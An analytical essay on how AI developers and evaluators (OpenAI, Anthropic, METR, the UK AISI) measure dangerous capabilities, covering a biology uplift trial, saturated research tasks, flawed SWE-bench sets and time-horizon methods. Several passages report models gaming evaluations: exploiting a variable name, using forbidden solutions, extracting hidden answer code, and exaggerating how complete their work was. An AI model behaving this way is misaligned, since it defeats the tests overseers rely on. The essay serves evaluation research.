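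OpenAI still needs to rule out Critical capability, the level above High, which covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat or completing the full engineering cycle without human intervention. It has changed its tests for Critical much more freely. For Astra it kept Dyno's virus-shell test (Anthropic also uses a version), retired two others, and added three that use unpublished experimental data. In one of the retired tests, the model had to find the single protein out of five that binds to a target, but was not told that there was only one. Some interim versions of the model inferred this from the name of a variable in the test environment, which would let them score about 20% by guessing, against a threshold of 30%. The other retired test graded DNA designs against another model's predictions, so a high score could mean that the model had learned to imitate that model's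 mistakes.

OpenAI published results on both tests one last time to explain their limitations. It had begun working on the replacements before it tested Astra, and Astra scored far below both thresholds, which gives some reason to doubt that OpenAI dropped the tests because of Astra's scores. OpenAI calls the new thresholds preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

### The randomised trial

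Outside researchers have run a large study of the kind that OpenAI said could change its mind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, followed by 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques.

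The five tasks together modelled reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that cannot cause disease. Participants had to work out the methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers registered the design in advance, and staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

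Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI help cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Smaller outcomes favoured the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, just short of significance, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. Because so few people finished, the researchers then pooled the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. The model's central estimate was that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62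 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. If 40% of novices could do a task with the internet alone, about 57% could do it with AI at that estimate. The 1.42 figure is the best single estimate from the trial, but it depends on the model's assumptions.

### How both results can be right

Hong and colleagues chose the AI models for their scores on ProtocolQA, the Virology Capabilities Test and a set of cloning questions. The models included o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold, and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic could not rule out had reached the company's own threshold. The trial therefore tested directly whether good answers on such questions lead to success in the laboratory.

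The models' high question scores are compatible with the trial's null result because the novices had to do more than the questions require. Experts write the questions, but a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. In the trial, models often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task. The AI group asked for materials sooner, but did not choose the right ones more often. Some skills are also hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Elicitation was weaker too, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. However, participants who used the models more did not do better in cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

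The trial was also too small to detect a moderate effect. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice needs both the right knowledge and the practical skill to apply it, that AI raises the share with the knowledge from 30% to 60%, and that 20% have the skill. The completion rate then doubles from 6% to 12%. According to Hong and colleagues, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which is roughly this change. They had planned the trial expecting much higher completion rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

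The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of 2026. GPT-5 became available only on day 28 of the study, and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Hong and colleagues point out that newer biology-specific systems make fewer of the sequence-analysis errors that held back the DNA assembly task, and they warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. By the summer of 2026, SecureBio had found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert on each of its four knowledge benchmarks, although its own experts still had to make up for the model's poor judgment. People may also have become better at using AI. On the other hand, participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the steps into one project, so real novices would face obstacles that the trial left out.

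### What score would change the conclusion

Shortly before the trial began, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticised developers for not explaining how their scores led to their conclusions or what result would change their minds. Its complaint about o3 also applied to other companies. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic published thresholds for many biology tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests decided the outcome. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had said that its LAB-Bench evaluation was saturated and no longer valid for a rule-out, but its Claude 4 report did not mention this warning. The omission is serious because readers who don't know that a legacy test has expired may treat its result as current evidence.

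One commenter on the critique argued that very high thresholds are defensible. Current tests do not require models to work with long contexts or learn continuously, he wrote, so a high score is weak evidence of usefulness in real life. The Hong trial gives this argument some support. But the commenter agreed that Anthropic's lack of transparency was a problem, and he could not see why the company had judged Opus 4 possibly dangerous but not Sonnet 4.

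The reply is a good reason for a developer not to treat a high score as proof of danger, but it doesn't excuse failing to specify what would count as proof. OpenAI's 2026 cards address about half of the criticism. They give a numerical threshold for each set and the number of thresholds the model exceeded, but not whether two passes out of four would still lead to a High rating, or how small an effect in a laboratory study would be enough to remove that rating. If OpenAI published that effect size before the next trial, outsiders could check whether the company kept to it.

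### Questions or trials

OpenAI can run its question sets on every model and repeat them when it finds an error in the settings. The Hong trial took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time, and its results appeared six months after it ended. Between then and November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2. A more conclusive trial, with 90% power to detect a rise in completion from 6.6% to 12.4%, would need about 430 people per group by a rough calculation, nearly six times as many as the Hong trial had.

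There are cheaper options in between. Measuring progress through each step, as Hong and colleagues did, gets more information from each participant than counting only those who finish. Simulation needs no human participants. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test in which GPT-6.2 Astra carries out a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms. A developer could repeat such a test for each model, but it measures what the model can do alone and gives no direct evidence about whether the model can teach a novice.

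The question sets could also help developers decide when to pay for a new trial. A developer could run the models from the Hong trial and each new model on the same questions with the same settings. A large improvement over the 2025 models would mean that the trial's findings no longer applied and another trial was due. This would work only with a question set on which scores can still rise. ProtocolQA is the best candidate, since Astra is still below its expert threshold and Hong and colleagues used scores on a version of it to choose their models. The two sets that OpenAI is considering retiring would be poor choices, because a stronger model might score no higher on them.

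## AI research and coding tests that were dropped

Anthropic still reports its old biology scores, but it has dropped its automated tests of AI research. It released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without running the tasks it had used to check earlier models. The tasks addressed the risk that a model able to do AI research could speed up progress until developers' methods of assessing and reducing risk no longer kept pace. Anthropic also regards skill at AI research as an early sign that a model could do research in other fields, such as weapons development.

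When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had two suites of tasks for ruling this out.

### The research tasks

In the first suite, the model has to write or improve a piece of software, usually for machine learning, and a program measures the result.

| Task | What the model has to do | Pass mark | Expert time Anthropic associates with the mark | Opus 4.6 |
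|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel optimisation | Speed up low-level code that does heavy calculation | 100× | between 1 and 8 hours | 190× at best |
| Time-series forecasting, medium | Predict with an error no larger than an expert's | 5.8 | 8 hours | 5.76 at best |
| Time-series forecasting, hard | The same, against a stronger expert result | 5.3 | not given | 5.86 at best |
| Language-model training | Speed up the training of a small model on an ordinary processor | 4× | 4–8 hours | 34× |
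| Text-based task | Build software around a weaker model so that it performs better | 0.9 | 8 hours | 0.975 at best |
| Four-legged robot | Train a simulated robot to move well | 12 | 4 hours | 20.96 and 21.99 in two variants |
| New compiler | Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of complex tests | 40 hours | 65.83% |

The second suite consists of exercises from training materials for alignment researchers and smaller versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to do most of them would not meet expectations for an entry-level researcher. It therefore set a conservative mark of 0.6, below which it could be confident that a model was under the threshold. Opus 4.5 had already scored 0.604, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124.

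Anthropic mostly compares the model with an expert's reference solution or estimates how long an expert would need to reach a given score. Both are weaker baselines than the scores of real participants on Dyno Therapeutics' RNA task. For the kernel task, Anthropic estimates that an expert would need one hour to reach a 4× speed-up, eight hours to reach 200× and forty hours to reach 300×. Nobody can check these estimates without paying experts to do the tasks.

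The longest task also represents only one working week, and each task gives the model a number to improve. A researcher has to decide what is worth doing and keep working for weeks when the goal is unclear. Anthropic's staff described these gaps in Opus 4.6, which they thought had enough "raw power" for much of the work but could not manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguity or weigh the organisation's priorities. Passing was therefore never strong evidence that a model could replace a researcher.

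### Why Anthropic stopped running them

Opus 4.6 passed most of the marks. Anthropic named time-series forecasting as the exception, though by its own figures the model also missed the mark on the compiler's complex tests. Anthropic concluded that the first suite was saturated or close to it, reported the results "for completeness", and said it was discontinuing the tasks. It still ran research tasks again in April on Claude Mythos Preview, which beat the top human performance on all of them, according to *Section 2*. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said that recent models had passed the highest human baselines on many of the tasks and that the results no longer played a significant part in its decisions about thresholds.

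Anthropic uses "saturated" loosely here, since a speed-up has no fixed maximum and the kernel task still separated the models well. The best speed-ups in *Section 2* are 252× for Opus 4.5, 190× for Opus 4.6 and 399× for Mythos Preview. The models had passed the human reference level, so the test could no longer rule anything out, but it could still have shown a trend.

The trend would have been hard to read, however, because the choice of scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its work, made a bigger difference than a new generation of model. Opus 4.6 reached 427× when Anthropic gave it an experimental scaffold, more than twice its result with the standard one and higher than the 399× of the stronger Mythos Preview. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools, and not only the model's own limits, were holding back some of the ability. If a developer kept the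 task for comparability, it would have to keep the old scaffold to show the trend and report a second score with the best scaffold available to show what the model can do.

Old tasks also need upkeep. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a Claude model to compare results across its automated tests and found grading failures and other faults. It also found that Opus 4.6 consistently used forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel test. Anthropic judged that the faults did not change its overall assessment, partly because it no longer relied on automated tests for the rule-out. That is reasonable, but it means that tests that don't affect the decision get less care, and comparisons based on neglected tests become less reliable with each model.

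The threshold had also changed by September. Under the newer definition, a model crosses it if it can substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace that it can attribute to AI. Failing the old tasks would still have ruled out the first condition, since a model that failed them could hardly replace the whole research staff. But passing them is now even weaker evidence that a model meets that condition, because replacing everyone is much harder than replacing a beginner.

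On balance, Anthropic lost little assurance by dropping the tasks, because no frontier model was likely to fail them again and they had no bearing on the second condition. But it lost an easy check for unexpected drops in ability, and outsiders lost the only series of AI research scores that covered several of its models. Running the suite once more on Mythos 5.1, while stating that the results would not affect the decision, would probably have taken little effort compared with the rest of the testing.

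### The staff survey

Anthropic had already based its decision about Opus 4.6 mainly on its staff's opinions. It asked 16 technical employees whether the model, given better tools and scaffolding, was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five and reported that each had either been judging an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It summarised the result as 0 out of 16.

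METR examined this evidence in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which assessed the risks from all the company's models. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted one of the five as answering negatively, although that person had never directly answered the question about the threshold. Anthropic said that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR thought the accurate result was 15 people below 50% and one without a direct answer. It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

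The survey's other problems were harder to correct afterwards. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to decide on the stricter safeguards, and one table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording might lead staff to understate the model's ability.

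Following up only with the five people who gave worrying answers could also bias the result, because it could lower the number of such answers but not raise it. If some of the five had misunderstood the question, some of the eleven may have misunderstood it in the opposite direction. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

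Even if the 16 had been a random sample of the research staff and none of them had held the opposite view, up to about 17% of all staff could still have held it (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). METR also doubts that people can judge how AI affects their own work, because developers in its earlier controlled trials judged it poorly.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, in the months since release, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on the original Risk Report alone. This weakens the case for replacing the tasks with the survey, because the evidence that convinced METR came largely from outside the survey, and some of it did not exist when Anthropic released the model.

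The survey doesn't give a comparable record either. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Claude, while the February one deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure roles. Its respondents reported a median productivity gain of 100% and a mean of 152%. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic published an average of about four times, calculated differently, and METR suspects that these self-reports were too high. A reader cannot tell how much of the rise comes from the model and how much from the choice of respondents and the method of averaging. Anthropic could have avoided part of this problem by asking the same people the same questions for each model, as it did with some of its biology experts.

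### Greenblatt's criticism

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had raised the general problem with the card for Opus 4.5, the previous model. He thought Anthropic was very probably right to place the model below its thresholds, but that the published evidence only weakly supported this. The autonomy tests were mostly saturated, which left an employee survey that Anthropic had described too vaguely for outsiders to assess. He based his own confidence on the assumption that Opus 4.5 was not a big leap from earlier models, on METR's measurements, and on guesses about tests and surveys he could not see.

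Greenblatt also objected to the survey's pass mark. Anthropic would have regarded the model as below the threshold if a majority of staff thought it could not automate a junior researcher's job and a majority put their speed-up at less than three times. Greenblatt pointed out that even a quarter of staff believing the model could do the job would be strong evidence of a real chance that it could. In the Opus 4.6 survey, five of 16 (31%) said it could before Anthropic contacted them. By Greenblatt's standard, these first answers were a warning, and the conclusion that the model was below the threshold depended on the follow-up conversations.

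Greenblatt recommended using tasks that take a person a week or two, surveying people who had used the model for more than a week or two, and publishing the exact questions. He would also have accepted Anthropic admitting that good evaluation was too hard and that it had other priorities, as long as it stopped presenting the result as assurance.

Anthropic has a partial answer. In the Opus 4.6 card, it argued that measuring a model's real effect on its research could be more efficient and eventually more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks. This is plausible, since every fixed set in this area has gone out of date quickly. It also admitted that ruling out the capability threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and that a near-future model would very probably cross it. It had promised to publish a sabotage risk report, to the standard the threshold requires, for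 every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. That promise addresses his complaint better than a new test would, because the safeguard no longer depends on a subjective judgment about capability.

The part about outsiders remains largely unanswered. For Mythos 5.1, the most important evidence is that staff used the model extensively in their daily work before release and did not find it close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic says they saw it state guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerate how complete its work was, ignore instructions and repeat actions that were not working. But Anthropic quotes no specific cases in the card, and it has redacted many of its internal measures of acceleration from the public version of its latest Risk Report. The people making the judgment know the work better than any outsider could, but they work for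 the company whose release depends on that judgment.

### CoBench

Anthropic's new test, CoBench, partly returns to numerical scoring. Each problem is a fault that Anthropic's engineers once had to diagnose. The model receives the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from before anyone had found the cause, and has to find it. Another model then compares its answer with the engineers' diagnosis. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and possibly much higher.

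Any score below 85% counts as evidence that the model can't replace the staff, and the gap shows how far away it is. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the August 2026 Risk Report, gives 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for "Model 2", an internal model Anthropic does not plan to release. The problems are also more like real work than the old tasks, because the evidence is scattered through a large organisation's records and much of it is irrelevant. But diagnosing a fault is only one part of research, and CoBench does not test whether a model can choose a good question or design an experiment.

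Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on a slightly larger set of CoBench problems than it used for the August report, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable, although it believes the extra problems made little difference. It could have kept the results comparable by also publishing each new model's score on the original problems alone, which would have required no extra runs.

On the larger set, Mythos 5.1 did somewhat better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5. Staff, however, found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the score might be an artefact of the test, because Mythos 5.1 tends to run shorter investigations for the same budget, but did not think this changed the absolute score much. The explanation may be right, but it would mean the test elicited the model's abilities weakly. Anthropic could check by telling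 the model to keep investigating until it had used up its budget. Mythos 5.1 scored too far below 85% for this to matter, but it will matter for a model that scores 80%.

### Falling confidence

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rates the risk from automated research as low. It is less confident than in its earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests have saturated and it sees early signs of a possible acceleration. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company considers its research significantly faster because Claude writes most of its code, but not yet twice as fast.

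The report continued a months-long decline in confidence. Anthropic had called the rule-out for Opus 4.6 its most tenuous so far, and it was less confident in its judgment on Mythos Preview than for any earlier model. Each time, it reached the same conclusion on weaker evidence. Rerunning the old tasks would not have reversed this, but harder ones might have. When METR tested Mythos 5.1 before release, it still found the model's work below expert level on the tasks that needed the most judgment.

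The other evidence has limits too. Mythos 5.1 is roughly on the trend of recent models in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. But Anthropic acknowledges that its measures of acceleration lag, so it would have difficulty detecting a very recent change. A task-based test can reveal a problem before release, whereas a measure of research speed can reveal one only after the company has used the model for some time.

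Disclosure has partly made up for the lost scores. thezvi writes that he was sceptical of the Risk Reports at first, but that Anthropic reveals a lot of new information in them that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. Outside checking has not kept up. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, can demand an external audit of the reports but had not asked for one.

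### SWE-bench Verified

Anthropic could drop its own research tasks without affecting anyone else's tests, but SWE-bench Verified was a public test that both OpenAI and Anthropic used to assess risk. It collects real bug reports from Python projects on GitHub. The model reads a report and the relevant code and writes a fix, and automatic tests then check whether the fix works. OpenAI published it in 2024 as part of the preparedness work under its safety framework, because it wanted a reliable measure of how well models could do software engineering on their own. The original SWE-bench contained unfair problems, so OpenAI had software developers check a sample and kept 500 that seemed sound.

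Anthropic used the 45 problems that would take an engineer more than an hour. It tied them to the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, a lower threshold than replacing a researcher. A model reached the mark if it solved more than half of the problems on average over ten attempts. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 of 45, just below the 22.5 mark, and Opus 4.5 had done about as well.

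Less than three weeks after Anthropic published that result, OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that models often failed and judged at least 59.4% of them flawed because their tests rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, stopped using it and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro.

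OpenAI deliberately examined the problems that models got wrong, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or at least 16% of the 500, which is still enough to change how one should read the Opus 4.6 result. If three of Anthropic's 45 problems had tests that no correct solution could pass, and the model solved none of them, it would have solved 21.24 of 42 sound problems, or 50.6%, which is above the mark. If the hard problems were flawed at the same 16% rate as the whole set, about seven would be flawed, and the model's score on the rest would be about 56%.

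Having seen the problems in training has the opposite effect, because a model that remembers the answer will score higher than its ability warrants. The published figures don't show which error was larger for Opus 4.6, so a score this close to the threshold could not show whether the model was above or below it.

The error did no harm in this case because Anthropic had already met the security requirements that came with the lower threshold. But there had been reason to suspect a problem. Opus 4.6 had passed several tasks that Anthropic equated with about eight hours of expert work, yet it failed more than half of a set of bug fixes that started at one hour. Such different results on tests of related skills suggest that at least one test is faulty, and reading the failed attempts would have been the way to find the fault.

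### The replacement fails too

SWE-bench Pro is a harder set of coding problems from Scale AI. OpenAI recommended it, then withdrew the recommendation about five months later, in July 2026, because it judged about 30% of the 731 tasks to be broken. That is a larger share of the whole set than the audit had shown to be flawed in SWE-bench Verified. In September, Anthropic still included SWE-bench Pro in its general capability results for Mythos 5.1, but not in its risk assessment.

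Memorization and bad tests distorted scores on SWE-bench Verified, but a developer that followed OpenAI's advice to switch would have spent five months using a test whose faults nobody had yet measured. For ruling out danger, the new test was the greater risk. If its broken tasks reject every correct solution, the highest possible score is about 70%, so a threshold of 50% would require a model to solve 71% of the sound tasks. A model that could solve 65% of them would score 45.5%, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it was below the threshold. People would also tend to trust that conclusion, because the test was new and models still had room to improve on it.

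The known faults in the older test are easier to correct for. Once OpenAI had identified the flawed problems, anyone with the old results could remove those problems and recalculate past models' scores without rerunning the models. The shorter test would have a continuous record of scores. Removing problems would not correct for models having trained on the questions, so the shorter test would be more useful for comparing older models than for making decisions about new ones.

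Developers can reduce the risk of a new test by checking it before they rely on it. OpenAI's audit suggests starting with the problems that every model fails, because broken problems and very hard ones produce the same scores. Developers can also run the old and new tests on the same models for a while. A large disagreement would be a reason to examine both tests more closely before relying on either.

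CoBench needs the same check. Its problems come from one company's records, and a model grades each answer against the cause that the engineers settled on. That cause may be incomplete, or the records given to the tested model may not be enough to identify it. A model can reach the 85% mark only if at least 85% of the problems are sound. If 30% were broken, as OpenAI judged in SWE-bench Pro, no model could score above about 70%, and CoBench scores would keep ruling out the replacement of research staff however capable models became. The best published score, 62.8%, is consistent with this. Outsiders would need Anthropic's private code and messages to check, but Anthropic could give a sample of the problems to engineers who had not worked on them and publish how many they solved.

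## Time-horizon measurements whose tasks ran out

METR's time horizon is harder to drop than Anthropic's research tasks, because people use it mainly to see how fast AI models improve, which requires old measurements as well as new ones. METR timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

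METR introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) with 170 tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it hired to do the tasks had about five years of relevant experience on average. METR sets each task's length at the average time of their successful attempts, or uses experts' estimates where it has no reliable times.

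The horizon measures how difficult a task a model can do, though people often take it for the time the model can work alone. A model is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. One of the measure's main authors at METR (2026) also warned, in a note on its limitations, that many people overstate its precision.

### From pass rates to a horizon

METR gives a model several attempts at every task and fits a curve to the passes and failures. METR (2026) sets out the formula in a March post on its modelling assumptions. If a task takes people a time t, the chance p that the model succeeds is

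p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. METR looks for the h and β that fit the results best. The curve depends on the logarithm of the task's length, so going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from four hours to eight.

Suppose a model has h = 2 hours and β = 1. On a 30-minute task, t/h is 0.25 and the chance of success is 1/1.25, or 80%. On a two-hour task it is 50%, and on an eight-hour task it is 1/5, or 20%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which for this model is 30 minutes. If β were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would be seven and a half minutes.

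The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model's horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks of a given length are in the suite.

### A larger suite in January 2026

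By the end of 2025, METR's suite had few tasks left that the best models could fail. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was about 21 hours. The suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, too few to show at what task length the model's success rate fell to 50%.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, leaving 102 of the original tasks unchanged. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose to 31. Opus 4.5's estimate rose to 320 minutes, and the upper end of its interval fell to about 12 hours. METR had timed people successfully on only five of those 31 tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

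METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a program from the UK AI Security Institute. Changing the tasks and the software together could have made it impossible to tell which had changed the scores, so METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. The table shows the time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, new software |
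|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | not reported | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 59 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | not reported | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 |

For Opus 4.5, the new software accounts for a fall of 19 minutes and the new tasks for a rise of 50. For o3, the same subtraction gives a fall of 16 and a rise of 43. These figures include random variation between runs, and when METR ran o3 on the new tasks with each program, the results were almost identical (116 and 119 minutes). METR needed the middle column to conclude that the software explained a relatively small share of the changes.

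The new tasks raised the estimates for strong models and lowered them for weak ones, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks it probably drew the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It decided a better suite was "worth this slight change in the quantity being estimated".

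That was a reasonable choice, but an outsider comparing the old doubling time with the new one could easily mistake the change for an acceleration in AI. METR published both sets of estimates, which guards against this. GPT-4's estimate fell by more than half although the model had not changed, so the difference clearly comes from the test.

METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models for which it had estimates. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, others had never been near the frontier, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. For these three, METR kept the old estimates and joined them to the new series. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days on both the old series and the joined one. The agreement is reassuring, but nobody knows whether GPT-3.5's estimate would have dropped as GPT-4's did. METR ran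 o1-preview and one early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before those models were withdrawn. An evaluator that waits until its old test is saturated may find that the models it needs for the comparison are no longer available.

### The correction of March 2026

Less than five weeks later, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. Its fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

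The effect was larger for strong models because their 50% horizons lie near or beyond the longest tasks in the suite. Suppose a model passes 80% of four-hour tasks and the suite has almost nothing longer. If the assumed steepness β is 1, the curve falls to 50% at 16 hours, and if β is 2, it falls to 50% at eight hours. The same results therefore give a horizon twice as long under the shallower curve.

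METR's March post gives a strange example of the same problem. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, but it occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell to nine hours. The better results lowered the estimate because a few odd failures no longer flattened the fitted curve.

Other reasonable choices also moved the result for Opus 4.6. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public reduced its horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because it had done very well on a handful of public tasks about optimising machine-learning code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. Alternative curves gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. METR estimated that 80% of its guesses at task length are within a factor of four of the true value. Random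 errors in these guesses probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are and inflate the highest horizons.

METR found that these choices generally kept the estimates inside its published confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. The intervals are therefore more useful than the single figures for decisions about one model. A 1.5-fold error matters much less for the trend over several years, because the horizon has risen from a few minutes to many hours.

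The correction also took much less work than the change of suite. METR had stored every pass and failure, so it could recalculate all its past estimates without running any model again. It publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. They cannot repeat most of the measurements, because about 85% of the tasks are private.

### Horizons beyond the suite

The larger suite lasted only a few months. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that even the expanded version was "now nearly saturated". On 8 May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours. A stronger model could therefore get much the same figure as Mythos Preview.

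A second problem appeared in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in its standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. Counting them as failures may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes would credit the model for the exploit. Dropping them would remove data from a suite that already has few long tasks.

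Exploitable bugs can also make an old suite outdated. A bug in a task does little harm while models are too weak to find it, but it can distort the scores of every model strong enough to do so. METR had removed or revised some tasks in January because they were easy to exploit, so a suite left untouched for comparability would probably have been in a worse state by June.

By August, METR's page listed several recent models without a time horizon, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In September, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five individual tasks to find out whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). The tasks included a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly, and a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated. A few well-chosen tasks can answer the question about research speed better than an average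 over a saturated task suite, but they don't extend the time-horizon series.

METR published a successor on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, says that the update has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but when models designed new AI evaluations in one open-ended task, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

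Longer tasks address saturation, but they make human baselines harder to get. Timing three people on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, so METR has a strong reason to estimate the length instead, and those estimates are noisy. The open-ended tasks need human judges, whose standards may change between one model's evaluation and the next. METR could check for this by having each new panel also score some answers from earlier models.

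### A fixed computing budget

METR changed its tasks, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately kept one of its test conditions old. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports a time horizon for hacking tasks that each involve a single, self-contained weakness. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The paper focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

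AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so the limit restricts how long it can work. AISI says the limit understates what models can do, but it makes results comparable over time. It also lets AISI continue the series, because without it models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

Under this limit, AISI estimated in February 2026 that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Leaving out any one model gave a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded this trend. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the limit had only postponed saturation.

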